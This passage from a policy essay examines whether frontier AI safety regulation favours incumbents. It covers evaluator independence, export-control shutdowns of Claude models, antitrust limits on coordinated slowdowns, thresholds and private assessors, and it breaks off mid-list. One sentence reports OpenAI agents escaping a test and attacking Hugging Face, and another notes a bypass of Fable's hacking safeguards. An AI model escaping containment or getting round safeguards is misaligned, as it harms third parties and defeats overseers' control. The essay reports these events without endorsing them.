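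Amodei's statement about SB 53 is too strong. The law exempts smaller frontier developers only from its heavier duties, and they still have to publish a report on each new frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a later federal draft added a revenue test for "frontier developers", which the state laws lacked. Anthropic was more accurate in saying that SB 53 spares smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens".

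Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) proposes, a challenger that spends $900 million a year on research, just under the $1 billion threshold, would have no obligations if it also earned little. Anthropic was already proposing exemptions before Sacks made his accusation. Its transparency proposal of July 2025 excluded small developers, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

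Above the threshold, larger companies have the advantage. If compliance costs $10 million a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, a challenger that has just passed $1 billion in research spending would pay 1% of that budget, while Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its revenue. Both burdens are small, so the framework would not shut out such a challenger, contrary to what Sacks suggests, but it would hardly slow Anthropic down either.

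A compulsory wait would slow a leader much more. Amodei says he wants to restrain only the best models and leave those catching up alone. Suppose the leader is 64 days ahead and has to wait 60 days before using its new model for research, while the follower may start at once. The leader's head start on the next generation would shrink to four days. But Amodei's November principles cover companies at or near the frontier, and the wait applies to a "much more capable" model. If officials compare each model with the same company's previous one, a follower making a large jump would also have to wait, and would lose most of the advantage he promises.

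In September, Sacks also called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" and told them to stop pretending that they needed an approval process "that supersedes product liability" (reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Anthropic's framework contradicts the liability charge, because under it compliance with federal rules would not bring "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law.

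Sacks had a stronger case when he complained that evaluators would police companies behind the frontier. The framework's thresholds depend on size and computing, so they would cover a large company such as Meta however far behind it was. Meta could easily afford an evaluator, but it would have to follow rules that two of its competitors had helped to design.

He also proposed a test of sincerity. If the two companies thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they could slow down, and if they refused, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei has since said, in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when rivals are about two months behind, although outsiders cannot check when the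 training would otherwise have begun. A refusal would have proved less than Sacks thinks, because a developer that is careful alone loses sales however worried it is, as in the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test.

Some less prominent requests support the critics' case better. Anthropic's framework would create channels for large developers to tell the government and one another about "distillation attacks", in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model without permission. Stopping these attacks could prevent dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also make it harder for followers to catch up cheaply. The controls on chip exports to China that Amodei supports have the same two effects, since most of the close followers are Chinese. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also supports creating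 a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and gets most of its money from fees and fines on the firms it oversees. An AI version might be well informed, but the largest developers would probably provide most of its funding.

### Evaluators' ties to developers

A company could also gain from regulation if its friends did the judging. Most accusations of this kind concern METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should have desks, badges and laptops inside AI companies, and that Altman accepted the same arrangement for OpenAI within a day. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

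*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Townhall adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, finance much of the AI safety movement, and predicts that a regulator would take its advisers from groups they fund. Hot Air claims that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that regulation would rely on.

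METR says it depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free model access and computing credits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, so its personal connections extend beyond Anthropic. A donor with shares in Anthropic has a financial interest in how METR judges the company, and readers of METR's reports should know about that interest. But donating to METR does not amount to controlling it, and Karnofsky's marriage is not evidence of who writes its findings.

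The important question is whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than it treats other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism among patent examiners by comparing how the same examiner treated different firms, but METR's critics offer no such comparison. Bias also need not involve money. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that auditors and companies attend the same events, and thought this probably had some indirect influence. Evaluators who work in a company's offices would have far more contact with its staff than that.

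Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, and would bar the people who carry out a review from having major conflicts of interest. It suggests that evaluators disclose their funding, but does not address donors who own shares in the developer. METR might therefore qualify as an evaluator even if everything alleged about its donors is true.

A direct contract raises a more familiar problem, because the company under review pays its evaluator. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the loss might matter more to the managers responsible for it.

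Evaluators' independence would matter most under one of the safeguards that Anthropic suggests against overreach by officials. The agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's danger. It would need a finding of significant risk from the developer or the evaluator, or a fault in the process, such as missing reports or an evaluator who was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome. An evaluator friendly to the developer could then keep a dangerous model on the market as long as the agency found no fault in the process.

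## Approvals without a statute and exemptions from antitrust law

Anthropic wants Congress to define when officials may stop an AI model. In June 2026, without such a law, the Trump administration used its powers over exports to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Three months later, Amodei asked the government to let rival developers discuss slowing down together, which antitrust law may forbid. Either step could favour some companies over others, as the royal patents did, though neither creates a licence to build AI.

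### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs the National Security Agency to run a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and decide which models are "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It also directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners.

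Trump's order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on the voluntary scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer does not limit officials' other powers, including export controls. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue an official for ignoring the disclaimer.

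The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the scheme as voluntary oversight short of formal licensing, and noted that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

### The shutdown and the restricted launch

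Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. It replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the discovery came from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor that also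 builds competing models. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders publicly sided with Anthropic. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of approved customers, and described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to customers whose names it had shared with the government. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

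The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The White House then cleared GPT-5.6 for a general launch on 9 July, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

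Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics think the government is in effect licensing frontier AI without a statute. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who called it "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise Trump on AI, called it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against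 Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI accepted the government's request to stagger its rollout two weeks after the order against Anthropic, its main competitor.

The government says that developers take part voluntarily and that it used export controls only as a last resort. Unlike a firm that needs a licence, OpenAI could probably have refused to limit its launch without breaking any law. But the Commerce Department could then have issued an export order, and violating that order would have been an offence.

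More accurately, officials have the power to stop models, with no published limits, so developers ask first. If a developer released a covered model without asking and nothing happened, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary. The arrangement is worse for developers than many licensing laws in one respect, which is that it has no public criteria to meet and no clear route of appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that nobody outside knows when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out.

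### When discretion helps incumbents

In June, officials restrained the leading laboratories, although Sacks complains that approvals protect them. The 19-day shutdown was about 30% as long as Claude Fable 5.1's later 64-day lead over its closest open-weight follower. Customers who needed a top model during the shutdown could go to a competitor, a loss that grew by the day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

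Officials with discretion can also treat leading AI companies differently. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The two were still in court over the label when Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request. This does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, because Fable was already on sale when someone found a way around its safeguards, whereas GPT-5.6 had not yet been released. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and clear the model of a rival in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

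Over time, unpublished rules may favour the companies that officials already know. Anthropic's executives spent much of June meeting officials in Washington and now have a private understanding of what the government wants. A new developer has access to neither that understanding nor the classified threshold. It would have to learn the rules by negotiating, as Anthropic did, but with fewer lobbyists and less money to survive a shutdown. Anthropic lost 19 days when the government used its power, but that power could later protect the company from new competitors.

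None of these developers received an exclusive right, which is the main difference from a royal patent. The list of approved customers is closer to such a grant. De Mooy put it at roughly 100 organisations in August, chosen by unpublished criteria. If a model is unusually good at finding security flaws, a security firm on the list can offer its clients something its unlisted competitors cannot. De Mooy expects small firms and researchers to lack the standing to negotiate a place. The state may thus give some users of AI an advantage over others, even while it restrains the developers.

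### Payments for chip export licences

Anthropic got its models back in return for promises, while Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in exchange for licenses to sell them. The chips were Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had designed to be less powerful than their best products. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, counted the deal as a win for Nvidia, since China had been one of its largest markets.

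This arrangement most resembles Charles I's charge on soap of all the modern ones. The state forbids a trade, then lets named firms carry it on in return for a share of their revenue. But neither chip maker got a monopoly. Each had to compete with the other and with Chinese producers such as Huawei, so there was less rent to share.

A state that takes a share of revenue distorts prices less than one that raises a similar sum by charging for each unit. In the earlier example, a charge of 20 per unit raised the monopolist's price from 60 to 70 and brought in 600. If the state instead takes 25% of revenue, the monopolist raises its price to about 63 and the state receives about 581. At 15%, the price is about 62 and the state receives 354.

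Lawyers raised two objections to the deal. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids officials to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, or that chips made in Taiwan are not exports from an American state. Courts may never rule on the deal's legality, because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences.

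The charge is also hard to justify as policy, because a payment to the treasury does not remove any danger the chip sales pose to national security, and if the sales are safe, the government has no security reason to forbid them. A charge could make sense for sales whose risk is small enough to accept at a price, but nobody published a calculation weighing the risk against the payment.

The 15% share was still informal at the end of 2025, because the government had not published a regulation to implement it. Nvidia sold few H20 chips under it, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. The following month he turned this into a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which Nvidia would pay when chips bound for China passed through the United States for testing. An import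 tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form. It also replaces a private bargain with a published rule, though sellers still need a licence for each export.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A state can also confer an advantage by letting competitors cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies cannot argue that the agreement was justified.

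*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would promise not to develop or sell new products. The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions, all triggered when tests find a dangerous ability in a model.

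| Version | Who decides to pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | Developers, under terms they all accept | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor under separate contracts with each developer | Lower, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| Legal duty | Each developer, because a law requires it | Very low |

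For a pause to be effective, developers would need firm commitments, notice of each other's test results, inspections and penalties for cheating. These features also make a pause look like a cartel, and a prosecutor would use all of them as evidence of an agreement.

Safety may not be an accepted defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company that guessed wrong could face years of litigation and owe three times the damage it caused.

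Cooperation on safety research is easier to defend. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and partners who notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as partial and distinguishes companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables from companies that agree to slow down.

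### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among developers in democratic countries, and finally attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

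The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government mediation or a waiver, which he wanted only "for certain kinds of safety conversations". Anthropic had earlier asked only for official guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law already permits, in a request that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. Amodei preferred regulation that bound every American frontier company, but thought that companies should set standards together in the meantime because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he proposed putting speed limits into law.

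Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman disagreed about the law, saying that safety work need not wait for a waiver. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said much the same about the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had been under way for several weeks (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). Altman and Amodei may both be right, because comparing safety methods is probably already lawful, while agreeing on a maximum speed probably is not.

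The value of a waiver to the companies depends on which of these it covers. Suppose two leading companies split a market worth 100 a year equally, and each spends 30 on development to keep up with the other. Each earns 20. If they agree to spend only 10 each, they each earn 40, whether or not the agreement improves safety. The American Conservative makes the same argument about real companies, saying they could cut investment without fearing a more aggressive competitor. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

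Competitors that don't slow down limit that gain. If a third company kept developing at full speed and took 20 of the market, the two leaders would earn 30 each, still more than before. If it took 50, they would earn 15 each, less than if they had kept racing. A slowdown among the leaders alone is therefore a poor way to make money when followers are only months behind, unless something also holds the followers back.

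Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms feared that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times complained of "regulatory monopolies". Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but would not cover a joint slowdown. By mid-September the proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill.

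In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which antitrust experts gave their views on antitrust exemptions. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the experts, so they are not a representative sample of the profession, but their views match those of Felstead, who wants clearer rules and no general exemption.

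### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

Public statements alone make a weak case. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, because competitors often behave alike for their own reasons. OpenAI, for instance, had already paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies also have a constitutional right to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. The subscribers' case would be stronger if they could show that the private talks Lehane described had produced a promise to delay particular models. They would also have to show that the delay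 hurt them, for example by leaving them with a worse product for the same monthly fee.

### The industry codes of 1933

In 1933 the United States let competitors cooperate on a very large scale for a public purpose. Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act that June, when about a quarter of workers had no job. Many people blamed ruinous competition, which they thought had forced firms to cut prices and wages. Under the act, trade associations wrote "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. Once the president approved a code, firms that followed it were exempt from the antitrust laws, and breaking it was an offence.

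The president approved more than 500 codes in less than two years. They set minimum wages and maximum hours, and most also dealt with prices, often by forbidding firms to sell below cost. The cotton code restricted output by limiting mills' machines to two 40-hour shifts a week.

Wholesale prices rose by roughly 15% in the first year, but Franklin Roosevelt had also devalued the dollar and was paying farmers to grow less, so the overall rise does not show how much the codes contributed. Better evidence comes from single industries. In *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (2013), Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth compared neighbouring cement plants. Before the code, a plant charged less when its nearest competitor had low costs, as one would expect under competition, but once the code took effect the competitor's costs made no difference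 to the plant's prices.

Economists disagree about the codes' effect on the whole economy. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimated in 2004 that cartel policies, which they thought outlasted the act, explained about 60% of the gap between output and its earlier trend. Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2012 that the codes helped recovery, because people who expected prices to rise had a reason to spend sooner. His argument depends on the unusual conditions of the Depression, when interest rates were near zero and prices had been falling. All three economists accept that the codes raised prices.

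Under the act, codes were not allowed to promote monopolies or "oppress small enterprises". But the associations drafted the codes, and their largest members usually had the most staff and the best information. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that big firms dominated many codes and used them against small ones. The board heard mainly from people with complaints, so its report probably overstated the problem. Some small firms liked the codes, including independent shopkeepers who wanted price floors to protect them from chain stores.

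Small firms suffered most where low prices were their only advantage. Jacob Maged, a tailor in Jersey City, went to jail in 1934 for pressing a suit for 35 cents when New Jersey's version of the code required 40. Anyone can still open a shop under a minimum price, but a newcomer without a reputation may have no way to attract customers except by charging less.

Many firms began to ignore the codes during 1934, once they saw that the government seldom punished violations. The Supreme Court struck the system down in May 1935, in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business. The Court held that Congress had given the president too much power to make law and had regulated trade that only the states could regulate.

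The American Conservative compares Amodei's waiver to the codes, and notes that Gerard Swope of General Electric, whose plan helped inspire them, wanted to cover only firms with at least 50 employees. The comparison is a fair warning about letting large firms write an industry's rules, but it goes too far if it equates a waiver for safety conversations with a code that fixed prices. The danger is that the conversations would expand beyond safety, just as a campaign for fair wages led to a fixed price for pressing suits.

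After the codes collapsed, oil companies kept buying up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and said that federal officials had known about it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to meet regularly and develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump's approval would probably not protect them if they used those meetings to limit output.

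### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

A safety agreement differs from a cartel in restricting dangerous activity rather than sales. Developers who agreed not to train models above some level of ability until they had better safeguards would have no safety reason to raise the price of existing models, limit the number of chips that run them or divide up customers. If an agreement included any of these terms, its safety purpose would be hard to believe.

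The condition that ends the restriction also matters. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, work resumes once a model meets defined safety thresholds, so a developer that solves the problem early can move ahead. A cartel lasts as long as its members profit from it. An agreement that a company could leave only with its competitors' consent would look much more like a cartel.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

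perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test passage and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A better model would score lower, so the limit would be a minimum score.

A quota on a single number encourages companies to compete on everything else. When regulators fixed air fares, for example, airlines added flights. Kaplan, of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning. If he is right, such a limit would be a weak safeguard. It would also work poorly as a cartel, because followers would reach the same limit and compete on price. The leaders would profit mainly if they alone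 could afford the safeguards required to exceed the limit.

The reliability of a safety standard can depend on who votes on it. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a widely used fire safety code and vote against competing plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against a steel producer stand in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The plastic might still have been dangerous, but a vote by its competitors' recruits could not show whether it was. A new AI company could make the same complaint if its competitors' staff decided whether its safeguards were adequate.

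Once an agreement began, spending and prices would provide evidence of whether it served safety or profit. In the example of the two leaders, a slowdown frees 40 a year. Putting most of it into safety research would support their stated purpose, while keeping it as profit would support the critics. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, and a cartel would try to stop this. But slower research could also slow the fall, since better methods help make models cheaper to run. A fairer test would compare the leaders' prices and profit margins with those of developers outside the agreement. If the leaders' margins widened while outsiders could not get the chips or permissions needed to win the leaders' customers, the agreement would be working as a cartel, even if its members sincerely wanted safer AI.

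## Rules that make entrenchment less likely

A safety law can help established AI developers even if they have no agreement with each other. General incorporation laws solved a similar problem by offering a charter to anyone who met fixed conditions. An AI law involves more choices, including which developers it covers, who assesses them, how long officials may take and who oversees the officials.

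### Coverage thresholds

A coverage threshold spares small firms the fixed costs of complying with a rule. It can be based on computing power, revenue or spending, but each measure misclassifies some developers.

| Measure | Wrongly covers | Wrongly spares | How to stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Small firms, once computing is cheap | Makers of efficient but dangerous models | Let a smaller model compute for longer when it answers |
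| Revenue | Big companies with a minor AI business | Rich laboratories that sell nothing yet | Delay sales |
| Spending on AI | Big spenders with weak models | Frugal makers of dangerous models | Split spending among related companies |

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then address dangers that no model threshold would cover, such as a company that protects a valuable algorithm poorly or runs hundreds of small models together. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if management fails.

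A company might split itself up to stay below the limit, but regulators could treat firms under common control as one, as bank regulators already do. Dangerous abilities that spread to small developers far behind the frontier would be harder to deal with, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. One partial solution, which the FRONTIER Act roughly follows, is to set a compute threshold for cheap duties, such as reporting, and a spending threshold for expensive ones, such as audits.

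Developers also have a reason to stay just below a spending threshold, since exceeding it by one dollar could cost them $10 million a year in compliance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a remedy borrowed from banking, in which duties increase gradually with a laboratory's recent size and reach. A dangerous test result would still tighten the controls at once.

Thresholds also need updating. Indexing does this automatically, and an inflation index works well for a spending limit. A compute limit could follow the frontier instead, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, that limit would rise from 5 × 10^25 operations to 2.5 × 10^26 in one year. But it would stop covering models that are as dangerous as before, since a model that can help someone make a virus does not become safer when a more capable model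 appears.

Periodic review lets officials consider such things, but it also exposes the threshold to lobbying and politics. Mehta notes that US officials tightened their rules for designating financial firms as systemically important in 2023, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

A law with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it. Congress used expiry dates to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose power over routes ended in 1981 and over fares in 1983. But each renewal also gives politicians a chance to ask the industry for money, and a deadlocked Congress might let a useful safety law lapse. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

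### Criteria, deadlines and reasons

A newcomer can learn from published criteria what it has to do. These criteria can be very precise. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) cites a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that such specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage developers to tick boxes. It recommends starting with broad principles, closely monitoring how developers apply them, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. This argument partly assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is probably true of Google but less so of a newcomer whose investors want to know whether it will be allowed to sell its models. A compromise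 would be to approve any developer that passes the published tests, unless officials identify in writing a danger that the tests missed.

Written reasons also make favouritism easier to detect, because a rejected company can compare its treatment with a rival's. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. If the developer asked the secretary of commerce to lift the order, the secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Courts could overturn a final order on limited grounds, for instance if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Appeals have to be fast as well as fair, because a start-up with only enough money for six months cannot wait a year for a decision.

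Deadlines prevent officials from blocking a company by ignoring it, but they can also cause rushed decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data.

Some laws go further and approve an application automatically if the agency misses its deadline. An EU directive of 2006 does this for many service businesses, but lets governments make exceptions in the public interest. Frontier AI is a good candidate for an exception. If an agency received ten models and could properly review only six before the deadline, automatic approval would release four unchecked models. Developers would also have a reason to file confusing applications at busy times. If one of the four was an open-weight model, nobody could recall it. It would be safer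 to send applications still undecided at the deadline to a second panel with its own short deadline, and to refund the developers' fees.

### Licensed private assessors

A single government agency may lack the experts to test frontier models, and if it is slow, everyone has to wait. Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which private regulators do much of the regulating. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

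The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every carmaker must hire one of them but may switch to another. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they cannot compete by being lenient, because the government measures the results and can revoke a licence. The government may also limit each regulator's share of the market.

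Judging assessors by their clients' accident records works best where accidents are common enough to count. Suppose a lenient AI assessor has five clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. After ten years, the assessor would still have about a 60% chance of a clean record. The government would therefore have to check the assessor's methods rather than wait for results.

The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified fell short of the safety standard, unless the assessor had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Assessors would have to report their sources of funding, which should help settle complaints like those about METR's donors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence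 of assessors, and on any barriers to entry.

Two other provisions weaken these safeguards. Each developer would hire its own assessor, and assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster. Immunity may attract more firms to the work, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification and takes no corporate donations, supports the bill. It also wants officials to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

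### Credit ratings and aircraft certification

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, show what can happen when companies pay their own assessors. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have usually paid, and they can shop around. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

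The downgrades alone do not prove bias, because many forecasters misjudged the housing market. Günter Strobl and Han Xia provided better evidence by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Competition did not solve the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

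Licensing also limited the number of credit rating agencies. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission decided which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes, but it published no formal criteria, and by the end of 2002 only three agencies were left. Congress set conditions for registration in 2006. The same three still issue more than 90% of ratings, so licensing under published conditions does not guarantee that newcomers will win customers.

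Aircraft certification takes delegation further, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and FAA officials responsible for important decisions did not fully understand the change. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure.

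Delegation can work. American aviation regulators have relied on it for decades, during which flying became much safer. But the FAA needed enough experts of its own to know which decisions to keep, and it needed Boeing to tell it about important changes.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether a different way of hiring auditors would make them more honest. Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Some audits cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that auditors made up some of the figures.

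Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, while other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
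- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

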